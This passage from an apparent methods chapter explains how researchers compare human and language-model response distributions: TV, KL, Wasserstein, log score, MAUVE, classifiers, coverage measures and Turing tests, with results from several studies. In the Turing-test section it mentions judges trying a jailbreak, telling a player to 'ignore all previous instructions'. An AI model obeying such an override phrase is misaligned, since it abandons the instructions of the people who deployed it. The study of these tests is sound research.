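None of these formulas accounts for which answers are close to each other. That is fine for drinks, but it discards useful information on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Suppose people's answers on a four-point scale split 10/20/40/30. One model moves 20 percentage points from "strongly agree" to "agree", and another moves them to "strongly disagree". Both have a TV of 0.2, though the second model's error is clearly worse.

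The Wasserstein distance pairs people with model answers as before, but measures how far apart each pair is and finds the pairing with the smallest average. For ordered options one step apart, this equals the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative shares:

W(P, Q) = Σ |Fᵢ − Gᵢ|

Here Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the shares of human and model answers at or below option i. The model that moved answers by one step scores 0.2, and the one that moved them by three steps scores 0.6. Researchers usually divide by the length of the scale, here three steps, to get a number between 0 and 1. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers this measure to KL and JSD for agreement scales, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) uses it for prices, bids and order quantities, where an error of one unit matters less than an error of ten.

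The Wasserstein distance requires a meaningful spacing between answers. Numbering the options 1 to 5 assumes that "neither" is as far from "agree" as "agree" is from "strongly agree", and "don't know" has no natural place on the scale. The distance also favours models that stay in the middle. Liu and colleagues measure alignment as one minus the normalised distance. On a five-point scale, no answer is more than two of the four steps from the centre, so a model that always answers "neither" scores at least 0.5. It would get 0.5 even if half the people strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed.

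### The likelihood of individual responses

All these distances need several human answers to the same question. Often there is only one, such as a customer's next message in a particular conversation. A researcher can then look up the probability that the model gave to each actual response x, and average the negative logarithms over n responses:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln q(xⱼ)

The negative log-likelihood, or log score, is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the human responses, and lower is better. A response with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and one with a probability of zero makes the score infinite.

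The log score's main advantage is that it is proper. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a penalty proper if, when responses really come from P, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than P itself. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. For the log score, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

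H(P) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the human answers, which the model can't change. The KL term is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 and therefore −KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0. KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a model gets the best expected score only by matching the human distribution exactly.

Many intuitive scores are not proper. Counting correct guesses, for example, favors the always-tea model, as shown earlier. TV has the same flaw when applied to one response at a time. The distance between a model's distribution and a single answer x is 1 − q(x), which averages 0.4 for the always-tea model and 0.54 for a model with exactly the right distribution. TV therefore needs a pooled human sample. For single yes-or-no responses, researchers can instead use the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome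 (1 or 0). It is proper and stays finite even when the model gives the observed response zero probability.

The table shows the three models' scores, calculated with natural logarithms. A model that matched the human distribution exactly would have an average NLL of 0.898, the entropy of the human answers.

| Model | TV | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | JSD | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.938 |
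| Uniform guess | 0.267 | 0.201 | 0.241 | 0.053 | 1.099 |
| Always tea | 0.400 | infinite | 0.511 | 0.164 | infinite |

The log score penalises overconfidence more than caution. If people split 70/30, a model that answers 80/20 and one that answers 60/40 are at the same TV distance from the human split, but KL(P‖Q) is 0.028 for the first and 0.022 for the second. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that, between errors of equal size, the log score favours the forecast with higher entropy.

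The log score is also hard to interpret by itself. The entropy of human behaviour is usually unknown in real data, so nobody can tell whether 0.938 is close to the best possible score. Comparing models on the same set of responses is safer.

### Scores relative to a uniform guess

A TV of 0.2 may be good on one question and poor on another. SimBench therefore compares each model with a uniform guess U:

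S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

A perfect match scores 100 and the uniform guess scores 0. The always-tea model gets 100 × (1 − 0.4/0.267) = −50, and the 50/30/20 model gets 62.5. Hu and colleagues chose the uniform guess as the baseline because it requires no knowledge about people. A baseline built on the most popular answer would already include some.

The score is unstable when people's answers are nearly uniform. Suppose 100 people split 51/49 and a model answers 56/44. The model's distance from the human split is 0.05 and the uniform guess's is 0.01, so the score is −400. If two more people had chosen the first answer, making the split 53/47, both distances would be 0.03 and the score would be 0. If people split exactly 50/50, the formula divides by zero.

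Hu and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.3, the model that scored −400 now gets 83. But the uniform guess gets 97 on that question, so a score of zero now marks a no-knowledge answer only when scores are averaged over the whole dataset.

### How a good score can mislead

When a group's answers are spread almost evenly, any model that spreads its answers will score well against that group. Suppose one group splits 35/35/30 between the three drinks and another splits 80/15/5. A uniform guess is 0.033 from the first group and 0.467 from the second, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the model shares the first group's tastes. This effect probably explains the odd match between OLMo-3.1-32B and Mongolians.

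*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found the same effect across 43 models, mostly from 2023 and earlier. Averaging each model's answers over the order of the options made them more even, and every model then seemed best aligned with the subgroups whose answers were most evenly spread. GPT-4 came closest to people, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of 25 questions.

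This casts doubt on some earlier conclusions about whose views models share. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that base models aligned most with Americans who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. These were also the income, ideology and religious groups whose answers on those polls were spread most evenly across the options. As a simple check, researchers can also score the uniform guess against each group and see how much closer the model comes.

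Pooling groups before scoring can also hide errors that cancel out, as in the earlier example of a model that reverses two groups' opinions but matches the pooled population. Scoring each group separately and averaging the two TV distances gives 0.6. But even an average TV can't distinguish a model that is 0.1 away on each of ten questions from one that is perfect on nine and completely wrong on the tenth.

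Agreement on the most common answer shows almost nothing about spread. The model that always answers tea gets the most common answer right, and so does one that gives tea 34% and the other two options 33% each. This is why token probabilities and verbalised percentages could do about equally well on the top answer in the World Values Survey tests but differ so much on the full distributions.

Two answer distributions can have the same mean but different spreads, so *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* measures the mismatch in mean and the mismatch in dispersion separately. For example, a change to the prompt might correct the average price that simulated buyers offer while leaving them all offering nearly the same price.

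### When each question matches but the answers do not fit together

A model can match the distribution of answers to each question and still produce combinations of answers that no real person gives. Suppose half of a population drinks tea, and exactly those people own a teapot. A model that draws each answer independently could match the 50% rate on both questions, but a quarter of its simulated people would drink tea without owning a teapot, and another quarter would own a teapot without drinking tea. The total variation distance would be zero on each question but 0.5 on the joint distribution of the two answers.

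In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for a related failure using 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared Phi-3, a small model, given persona prompts, with OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. They drew 500 answers per question for each group. On individual questions, OpinionGPT improved more than the persona prompts did for eight of the ten groups.

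They then calculated each group's average answer to each question and measured how strongly the averages for each pair of questions correlated across groups. For instance, two questions correlate if groups that value family highly also respect authority. Both methods were far from the human pattern of correlations. Their patterns correlated with it at 0.090 for OpinionGPT and 0.158 for persona prompts, while the patterns from two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999. OpinionGPT was somewhat closer on the size of the correlations, with a typical error of 0.638 against 0.679, so neither method was clearly better.

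This experiment measures differences between groups. It can't show whether one person's answers are consistent with each other, because Williams and colleagues drew every answer separately and so simulated no individuals. They suggest having the model answer the questions in sequence, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The log score can test this approach directly on real people's answer sheets. In the teapot example, a model that ignores the first answer has an average NLL of 1.39 for the pair of answers, while one that uses it correctly has 0.69.

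### What to report

A score is easy to misread unless the report also names the population, the elicitation method and the distance, including its direction, which logarithm it uses and how it is scaled. Meister and colleagues do most of this well. They calculate 95% intervals by resampling 1,000 times. The intervals for their two best models, Claude Opus and GPT-4, are ±0.006, twice the gap between the scores, so the results do not show which was better. Their leaderboard does not include a noise floor for the human data.

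Comparing a model's score with the distance between groups of humans can change how good the score looks. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared the labels that models and human annotators gave to the same texts. A combination of models had a TV of 0.49 from the annotators, close to the 0.45 between two groups of annotators and well below the 0.75 of a randomised baseline. With broader labels, the models scored 0.32 and the split annotators 0.19, so the models had more room to improve there. Splitting the annotators makes each group smaller and noisier, so the human figures are probably slightly higher than the lowest TV a model could be expected to reach.

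For the drinks example, a good report might read: "We asked 100 British adults to name a breakfast drink, and asked the model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 1. The total variation distance was 0.40 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.50). A uniform guess would score 0.27, and a second sample of 100 adults would score about 0.07."

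## Comparing free text written by people and by models

The formulas for comparing answer distributions need a list of options, and free text has none. If 200 people each write a paragraph about their breakfast, probably no two paragraphs will be identical. Splitting the people into two groups of 100 and treating each paragraph as an option would then give a total variation distance (TV) of 1 between the groups, the same as between people and a model that writes nonsense.

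The log score still works, because a model gives every text some probability, but it barely penalises bad output. Suppose a model matches people perfectly half the time and writes gibberish the other half. It gives each human text half the probability it should, which adds only ln 2, or about 0.69, to the text's total negative log-likelihood, however long the text is.

Researchers therefore reduce each text to something they can count or measure, such as a category or a set of grammatical features. If people's texts and a model's texts have the same distribution, their categories and features will too, so a difference larger than sampling noise means that the distributions of the texts differ. A match doesn't show that the distributions of the texts are the same, because the texts may differ in ways that the chosen categories or features don't capture.

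### Coding replies into categories

Psychologists often sort open replies into categories and count them. *HLB* (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) automated this for ten language experiments, two each on sounds, words, syntax, meaning and discourse. One tests whether an invented name sounds like a woman's (Pelcra) or a man's (Pelcrad). The final sample had 1,905 native English speakers, who each saw one item per experiment. Each of 20 models gave 100 replies per item. A program sorted the replies using grammatical analysis and pattern matching. The score for an item is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of human and model replies across the categories.

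The program's coding of 20,953 human replies agreed almost perfectly with manual coding (0.993, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that the program codes human replies reliably, but it could still miscode a model's replies if they are phrased unusually.

The models did worst on an experiment with ambiguous words such as "post", which can mean a job or the mail. Of the people who had just read "post" in its job sense, 20% gave it that meaning afterwards, compared with 18% of those who had read a synonym instead. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 52% and 38%, so reading "post" rather than a synonym made a difference of 14 percentage points for the model and 2 for people. The benchmark's formula penalizes such gaps only lightly. With natural logarithms, a 20/80 split compared with a 52/48 split scores 0.94, although the two are 32 points apart.

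The models are from 2024 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date. Among them, newer models weren't always closer to people. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than Llama 3 70B, but the third version of Mistral 7B scored lower than the first.

### Counting linguistic features

Coding detects only the differences that researchers thought to look for. Corpus linguists check for a wider range of differences by counting dozens of grammatical features at once. They count separately for each register, a variety of language tied to a situation, because people write news reports differently from chats with friends.

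In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared texts from seven open models with texts from people in five registers: spoken conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. They gave the models a description of each human text, such as its headline or the speakers' ages and topics, but not the text itself. They then counted 67 features, such as past-tense verbs and passives, in about 400 words of each text, representing it as a list of 67 numbers.

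They measured the gap between the two sets of lists with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity between two texts, which is 1 if their features are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = (average similarity of two human texts) + (average similarity of two model texts) − 2 × (average similarity of a human text and a model text)

If these averages were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, MMD² would be 0.6 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.3. If people and the model had the same distribution of features, all three averages would be equal and MMD² would be zero, apart from sampling noise.

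Nieth and colleagues estimated the noise floor by repeatedly comparing two sets of 600 human texts. In every register, the upper end of the 95% range was about 0.0025, and every model was well above it. Conversation was much harder to imitate than how-to articles. The Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and how-to articles. A single ranking across registers would have hidden these differences. Including one to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only slightly.

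All the models used longer words than people in all five registers. With a few exceptions in stories, they also used more nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("the implementation of"), more descriptive adjectives and more clauses like "opening the door, she...". In every register except conversation, their linguistic features varied less from text to text than people's did.

Some of these habits also appear in newer commercial models. Gruber (2026) quotes a comparison from *The Economist* in which models used more Latinate suffixes than people, wrote longer sentences and used fewer commas and semicolons. Em dashes are the best-known sign of AI writing, but only Claude still used more of them than human writers, and ChatGPT used the fewest in the study. A fixed list of telltale features can therefore become outdated after a single model update.

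### Comparing clouds of embeddings

Grammatical features carry little information about a text's subject. To include meaning, researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Texts about similar things tend to have similar embeddings. Each embedding can be treated as a point in space, so researchers can compare how the points for human texts and model texts are distributed.

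In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) turned this comparison into a single score. They took thousands of human texts and as many model texts, computed an embedding for each with GPT-2 Large, and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar texts, which serve as the list of options that free text lacks. The share of human texts that falls in each cluster gives a distribution P, and the share of model texts gives a distribution Q.

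A model can go wrong in two ways: it can write things that people would not write, or fail to write things that they would. KL(Q‖P) measures the first error and KL(P‖Q) the second. To avoid infinite values, Pillutla and colleagues compare both distributions with a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. For each λ between 0 and 1, they plot the point

(exp(−5 × KL(Q‖R)), exp(−5 × KL(P‖R)))

The points form a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The area is 1 if the distributions are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap.

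If tea, coffee and water in the drinks example were three clusters, the model that answers 50/30/20 would get a MAUVE score of 0.99, the uniform guess 0.87 and the always-tea model 0.41. Small errors lower the score only slightly, but it drops sharply when a model never produces some kinds of text.

Pillutla and colleagues tested the MAUVE score on GPT-2 models continuing web pages. A model that always chose the most likely next word, which leads to repetitive text, scored 0.02. Ordinary sampling scored 0.88, and sampling with the least likely words removed scored 0.94. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE's ranking correlated at 0.95 with people's judgements of which texts seemed more human.

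Those models are now very old, and eight combinations are not many. The rankings barely changed when the researchers used between 100 and 5,000 clusters, but the scores can change with the set-up, so a MAUVE of 0.9 in one paper isn't comparable with 0.9 in another. The score also doesn't show how the texts differ.

### Training a classifier

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell human texts from model texts and measure its accuracy, which is directly related to the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions.

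Suppose a text y is equally likely to come from people, who write it with probability P(y), or from the model, which writes it with probability Q(y). The best possible classifier picks whichever source is more likely to write y, so its accuracy is:

½ Σ max(P(y), Q(y))

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. The sums of P and Q are both 1, and half the sum of the differences is TV, so:

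best accuracy = ½ (1 + TV) = ½ + TV/2

In the drinks example, the best classifier attributes "tea" to the model and anything else to a person. Out of 100 answers from each source, it gets all 100 of the model's right and 40 of the people's, or 70% overall. The formula gives the same result, because TV is 0.4. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, use an equivalent measure, twice the best classifier's error, which equals 1 − TV. (A footnote in their paper leaves the factor of ½ out of the definition of TV, but the result requires it.)

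The best possible classifier for free text is unknown, but it is at least as accurate as any real one. An accuracy of a on new texts therefore means that TV is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. Nieth and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their 67 features, using texts pooled from all their models. Accuracy ranged from 92.0% for how-to articles, which puts TV at 0.840 or more, to 98.8% for conversation, which puts it at 0.976 or more. An accuracy of 50% would not show that the texts match, because a better classifier might still separate them.

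Human judges are often poor at telling model text from human text because, as with the always-tea model, a lack of variety doesn't show in a single answer. Hashimoto and colleagues gave a classifier two numbers for each sentence: how typical 20 crowd workers thought it was, and the probability the model assigned to it. When they lowered the temperature of a headline-writing model from 1 to 0.7, the accuracy of a classifier that used only the human ratings fell from 71% to 54%, so the ratings alone could barely distinguish the model's headlines from human ones. The accuracy of the classifier with both numbers rose from about 74% to 87%, because at the lower temperature the model wrote more typical headlines but a much narrower range of them. The samples were small, with 100 human and 100 model headlines, but the shift is large.

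A classifier can tell model text from human text with high accuracy even when the differences don't matter. If a model copied people perfectly but ended every message with two spaces, the classifier could be almost always right. Model text can differ from human text in style, content or coverage. Suppose a customer would write "tea pls". A simulated customer who writes "I would be delighted to have a cup of tea" differs in style, and one who writes "coffee pls" differs in content. If every simulated customer writes "tea pls", each message is fine, but together they don't cover the range of what customers say.

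Writing style and meaning can change separately. A study of more than 880,000 texts, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that language models are making people's writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning.

### A computational Turing test

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) measured style and content on the same texts and tried several ways to improve both. They asked nine open models to write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating particular users. Eight of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 70B. The test covered 250 users on X, 492 on Reddit's politics forum and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky, with 20 replies for each.

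To measure detectability, they trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, on equal numbers of human and model replies. To measure content, they compared each model reply with the user's actual reply using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Pagan and colleagues began with a common method, a persona prompt describing the user's interests and way of writing. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform, so the total variation distance (TV) was at least 0.7. The median similarity to the real reply was only about 0.2 on X and 0.3 on Bluesky. These similarity scores are hard to interpret because Pagan and colleagues don't report how similar two people's replies to the same post are, and those might not be very similar either.

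They then built up the prompt in steps:

- **A persona description**, added to a bare request for a reply, made almost no difference to detectability and sometimes increased it.
- **Ten of the user's earlier replies** lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
- **Relevant earlier posts by the user**, which a search program retrieved, lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
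- **Fine-tuning on the users' replies** had mixed effects. It tended to help models that already had instruction tuning, but it made some of the others easier to detect.

The best combination for each model usually lowered detection accuracy by around 10 points. Models without instruction tuning were generally the hardest to detect, with accuracy of roughly 75% to 85%. The 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones.

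Finally, Pagan and colleagues had each model write 20 replies to every post and kept either the one a second classifier rated most human-like or the one most similar to the user's real reply. Keeping the most human-like reply typically cut the BERT classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. The table shows how each choice affected content.

| Median similarity to the real reply | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
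|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best prompt, most similar of 20 replies | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Best prompt, most human-looking of 20 replies | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and saying what the person said are competing goals. Their prompt experiments partly support this. The prompts that made replies hardest to detect as machine-written also lowered the median similarity, from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, 0.18 to 0.16 on X and 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. Pagan and colleagues suggest that the models learned to match the general style of social media at the expense of matching what a particular user would say about a particular post.

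The 20-reply experiment is weaker evidence that the two goals conflict. If they did, the most human-looking reply would rarely also be the most similar to the real one. The two coincided in about 5% to 10% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance if the goals were unrelated. Choosing the most human-looking reply also left similarity close to what the best prompts achieved without selection. Among the replies a model already produces, style and content look nearly independent. Choosing the most similar reply requires having the real one, so this method can show what a model is capable of but can't be used to simulate an unknown answer.

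The remaining differences were partly emotional. Toxicity helped to separate people's replies from models' replies on all three platforms, and it remained useful after the improvements. Average word length became the most useful clue overall. The models may have been easier to detect partly because they had to write one sentence, while the real users did not. The models are also small, so the exact detection accuracies may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

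### Predicting what a person writes or does next

*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) had language models simulate people talking to a chatbot. It used WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations, mostly with GPT-3.5. Given a person's first message and the chatbot's reply, a model had to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would stop. The first experiment used nine open models, 46 prompts and 2,000 English conversations, which produced 828,000 simulated messages.

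The researchers compared real and simulated messages on 21 measures of wording, grammar, meaning and style, such as length, politeness and topic. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the real and simulated messages across conversations. A high correlation for length means that the model wrote longer messages in conversations where the real person did. A model whose messages were always twice as long as the real ones would have a perfect correlation, so a high correlation doesn't show that the lengths matched. The study therefore tests how well models predict individuals more than how well they match a distribution.

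The correlations were generally low, and the choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Twelve human annotators who wrote next messages for some of the same conversations did better than the models on grammar, but no better on wording, meaning or style. Low correlations alone are therefore not a sign of machine-like writing.

People were clearly better than the models at predicting when a conversation would end. The models continued the conversation between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time, depending on the model, and predicted real endings less well than a coin toss would, while the annotators did better than a coin toss. Chen's simulated matchmaking customers similarly kept considering an offer when real customers had lost interest.

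Ivey and colleagues then simulated 100,000 conversations with three of the models to see when simulation works. The simulated messages were closest to the real ones when the person's first message was long and polite, with few typing errors and no abuse. They were also closer for stories than for programming. Simulated messages varied little between conversations, so they matched the real ones best when the person wrote like a language model. In the version published in 2026, Ivey and colleagues conclude that the models cover only a narrow range of human dialogue. They found similar results in Chinese and Russian.

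The same kind of gap appears in actions, which are easier to count than sentences. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) compared models with records of real online shoppers and found that models without extra training tended to buy more often than people did. *A Computational Framework for Evaluating Human-likeness in LLMs' Open-ended Human Behaviors* (ICML 2026) covers shopping, answering open questions and moving around a city. It uses large collections of real behaviour from the web and scores models on rationality, consistency and diversity. Even the best model differed significantly from real users.

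### What people write and models leave out

None of these comparisons identifies which human texts a model never comes close to. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) introduces a method that does. It computes embeddings for a set of human responses and draws a circle of the same size around each one, with a radius equal to the typical distance from a human response to its 15th-nearest neighbour. A human response is covered if at least one model response falls inside its circle. The method also counts how many model responses fall inside at least one human circle.

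In their example, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model's output lists lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's answers cover three of the four human answers, missing the belt. Two of the model's three answers are close to a human one, and the lash is the exception.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much an equally large human sample covers, since a second group of people would not cover everything either. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on listing uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The table gives the averages at temperature 1.

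| Task | Model responses close to a human one | Second human sample close to a human one | Human responses covered by models | Human responses covered by second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 92% | 90% | 50% | 89% |
| Unrelated words | 97% | 93% | 55% | 89% |
| Fan fiction | 96% | 90% | 53% | 89% |

The models' responses were slightly more likely than people's to be close to a human response, but they covered far fewer of the human responses. The models mostly repeated the kinds of things that many people write. The gap in coverage was largest for unusual human responses, those far from the centre of the distribution.

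Lowering the temperature to 0.3 cut coverage to 21% for the rope, 22% for the words and 40% for fan fiction. Larger models were not consistently better, and the combined output of several models still covered less than one human sample. The shortfall depends on the radius of the circles. For fan fiction, the models covered 36% as much as people did at one radius and 70% as much at another, averaged over both temperatures.

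Yang and colleagues then compared 1,085 fan-fiction passages that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, covered with 915 that it missed. The covered passages were 30 percentage points more likely to mention a character from the books, 20 points more likely to mention a familiar place such as Hogwarts, and had more dialogue. The missed passages more often included characters from outside Harry Potter and had more sentence fragments. Romances between a man and a woman were 6 points more common in the covered passages, while romances between men were 3 points less common, a difference that could be due to chance.

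The fan-fiction comparison is not quite fair to the models, because they wrote complete stories of 200 to 250 words on request, while the human texts were pieces people had published for other fans. This difference could explain some of the fragments, but it seems less likely to explain the missing characters. The comparison also favours the models in one way, because "covered" is a loose standard. Two people and two language models judged pairs of neighbouring passages and found the events clearly similar in only 32% of the covered pairs, compared with 11% of the uncovered pairs and 42% of the pairs of human passages.

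## Asking judges to tell the model from the person

Feature counts, embeddings and classifiers compare existing texts. In a Turing test, a judge chats with hidden partners and tries to tell the human from the machine. The judge can ask follow-up questions, make jokes or type nonsense to see how each partner responds.

### Turing's game and the two-party version

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing described the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players. In his opening example, a man pretends to be a woman, and a woman tries to help the judge. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. His benchmark was how well one person can pass for another. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) points out that Turing's better-known figure of 70% was a forecast, not a pass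 mark. He expected that in about fifty years, judges would make the correct identification at most 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

Most recent three-party tests leave out the man and the woman. A person and a model each try to convince the judge that they are the human, and the model's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it. The usual pass mark is 50%. If a model's side of the conversation had exactly the same distribution as a person's, swapping the two players would not change what the judge sees, so any judge, however skilled, would pick the model half the time.

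In the two-party version, which Turing described in 1952, the judge has to say whether a single hidden player is a person or a machine. Here 50% has no special meaning, because judges also mistake people for machines. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) turned this version into an online game that attracted more than 1.5 million players in a month. Each chat lasted two minutes, with messages of up to 100 characters, and the bots had invented names and jobs and made deliberate spelling mistakes. Players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, 73% when their partner was human and 60% when it was a bot.

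Players were better at telling bots from people than Jannai and colleagues suggest when they describe 60% accuracy on bots as not much better than chance. Players judged 73% of people to be human, but only 40% of bots. Someone who couldn't tell the difference and answered "human" 73% of the time would have been right about only 27% of the bots. The gap between 73% and 40% would probably have been wider if many players hadn't imitated bots for fun.

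A model's score in a two-party test therefore needs a human score for comparison. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, cite an earlier test in which judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games and real people for people in 66%. Without the second figure, the first looks like a pass. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, add that a judge in the three-party game can compare the machine with a real person instead of an idea of one, and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

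Even in a three-party game, a 50% win rate does not by itself show that a model passed, because judges who were bored or guessed at random would produce the same rate against any program. A researcher also has to show that the judges could have noticed a difference, usually by including a weak program that they should catch. The researcher needs enough games too, because in a small test almost any win rate is statistically compatible with 50%.

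### 1,023 five-minute games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge chatted in two side-by-side windows for up to five minutes, then chose which chat partner they thought was human and gave a reason.

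The language models were GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. The weak program was a version of ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All the language models received the rules of the game and some recent news. A short prompt told them only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. Jones and Bergen also tested GPT-4.5 and Llama with a longer prompt, which told them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen these two models and this persona from a pilot with seven models and five prompts, so the experiment tested combinations that already looked promising.

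| Machine player | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% |

Over both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. Llama won 56% with it and 38% without. ELIZA won 23%, which shows that the judges were not just guessing, though that is still high for such an old program. Many judges chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, including one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

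Llama's 56% averages two different results. The students picked it slightly less than half the time, which could be chance, while the Prolific participants picked it over the real person clearly more than half the time. A model can also "pass" easily when there are few games. With the short prompt on Prolific, GPT-4.5 won 42% of 76 games, which is not significantly below 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 53%.

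The persona had such a large effect that one could ask whether the model or the person who wrote the prompt passed the test. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs some instructions, and that a language model with none would fail at once by admitting to being an AI. They also note that a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. This seems a sound defence of the result, but the short prompt had already told the models to pass as human, and GPT-4.5 with that prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The models could act like a convincing person when the prompt described one, but were much worse at working out for themselves what would convince a judge.

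Judges mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The judges who did best typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the player to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that human experiences are easy for models to imitate because people have written so much about love or the wind on their faces.

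When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Verdicts were more accurate when judges based them on how a player handled questions, or on a player not knowing something that "any AI should know".

The students may have been harder to fool because they shared a campus with the human players and could ask about lunch spots or current slang. They also asked more logic and maths questions, but they were more accurate than the Prolific group with nearly every strategy, so the choice of questions doesn't explain much of the difference. Neither familiarity with language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently improved accuracy.

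### Longer games

Judges in the five-minute games had to split their time between two conversations, and a typical conversation had only eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, with 205 new participants from Prolific. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

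So both language models passed again, by a smaller margin. GPT-5's result can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's, but Llama and ELIZA were tested in both experiments. Among Prolific participants, Llama fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Either change could be due to chance, but both are what one would expect if extra time helped judges a little.

Temtsin and colleagues object to any time limit, since Turing never set one for the game itself. A limit may push judges towards simple questions, and a machine can use up the time with long answers. They ran the game without a time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the players in separate rooms. Judges identified GPT-4-Turbo correctly in 36 of 37 games, after an average of about 14 minutes.

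They also ran the man-and-woman game as a benchmark, which few others have done. Judges were right in 16 of 37 games (43%) and took 24 minutes on average. GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by Turing's own standard, because it misled one judge in 37 while the men misled 21 in 37.

Time is probably not the main reason these results differ from those of Jones and Bergen, whose 15-minute games were longer than the average untimed game with GPT-4-Turbo. The model and the prompt seem more important. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and its prompt asked for "formal language", answers of no more than two sentences and few questions, along with frequent grammatical mistakes, which is nearly the opposite of a slangy teenager. GPT-4o, a later model, lost about four in five of its five-minute games when it had no persona. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant effect of a game's length on accuracy, but there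 was only one error in the machine games, so accuracy barely varied.

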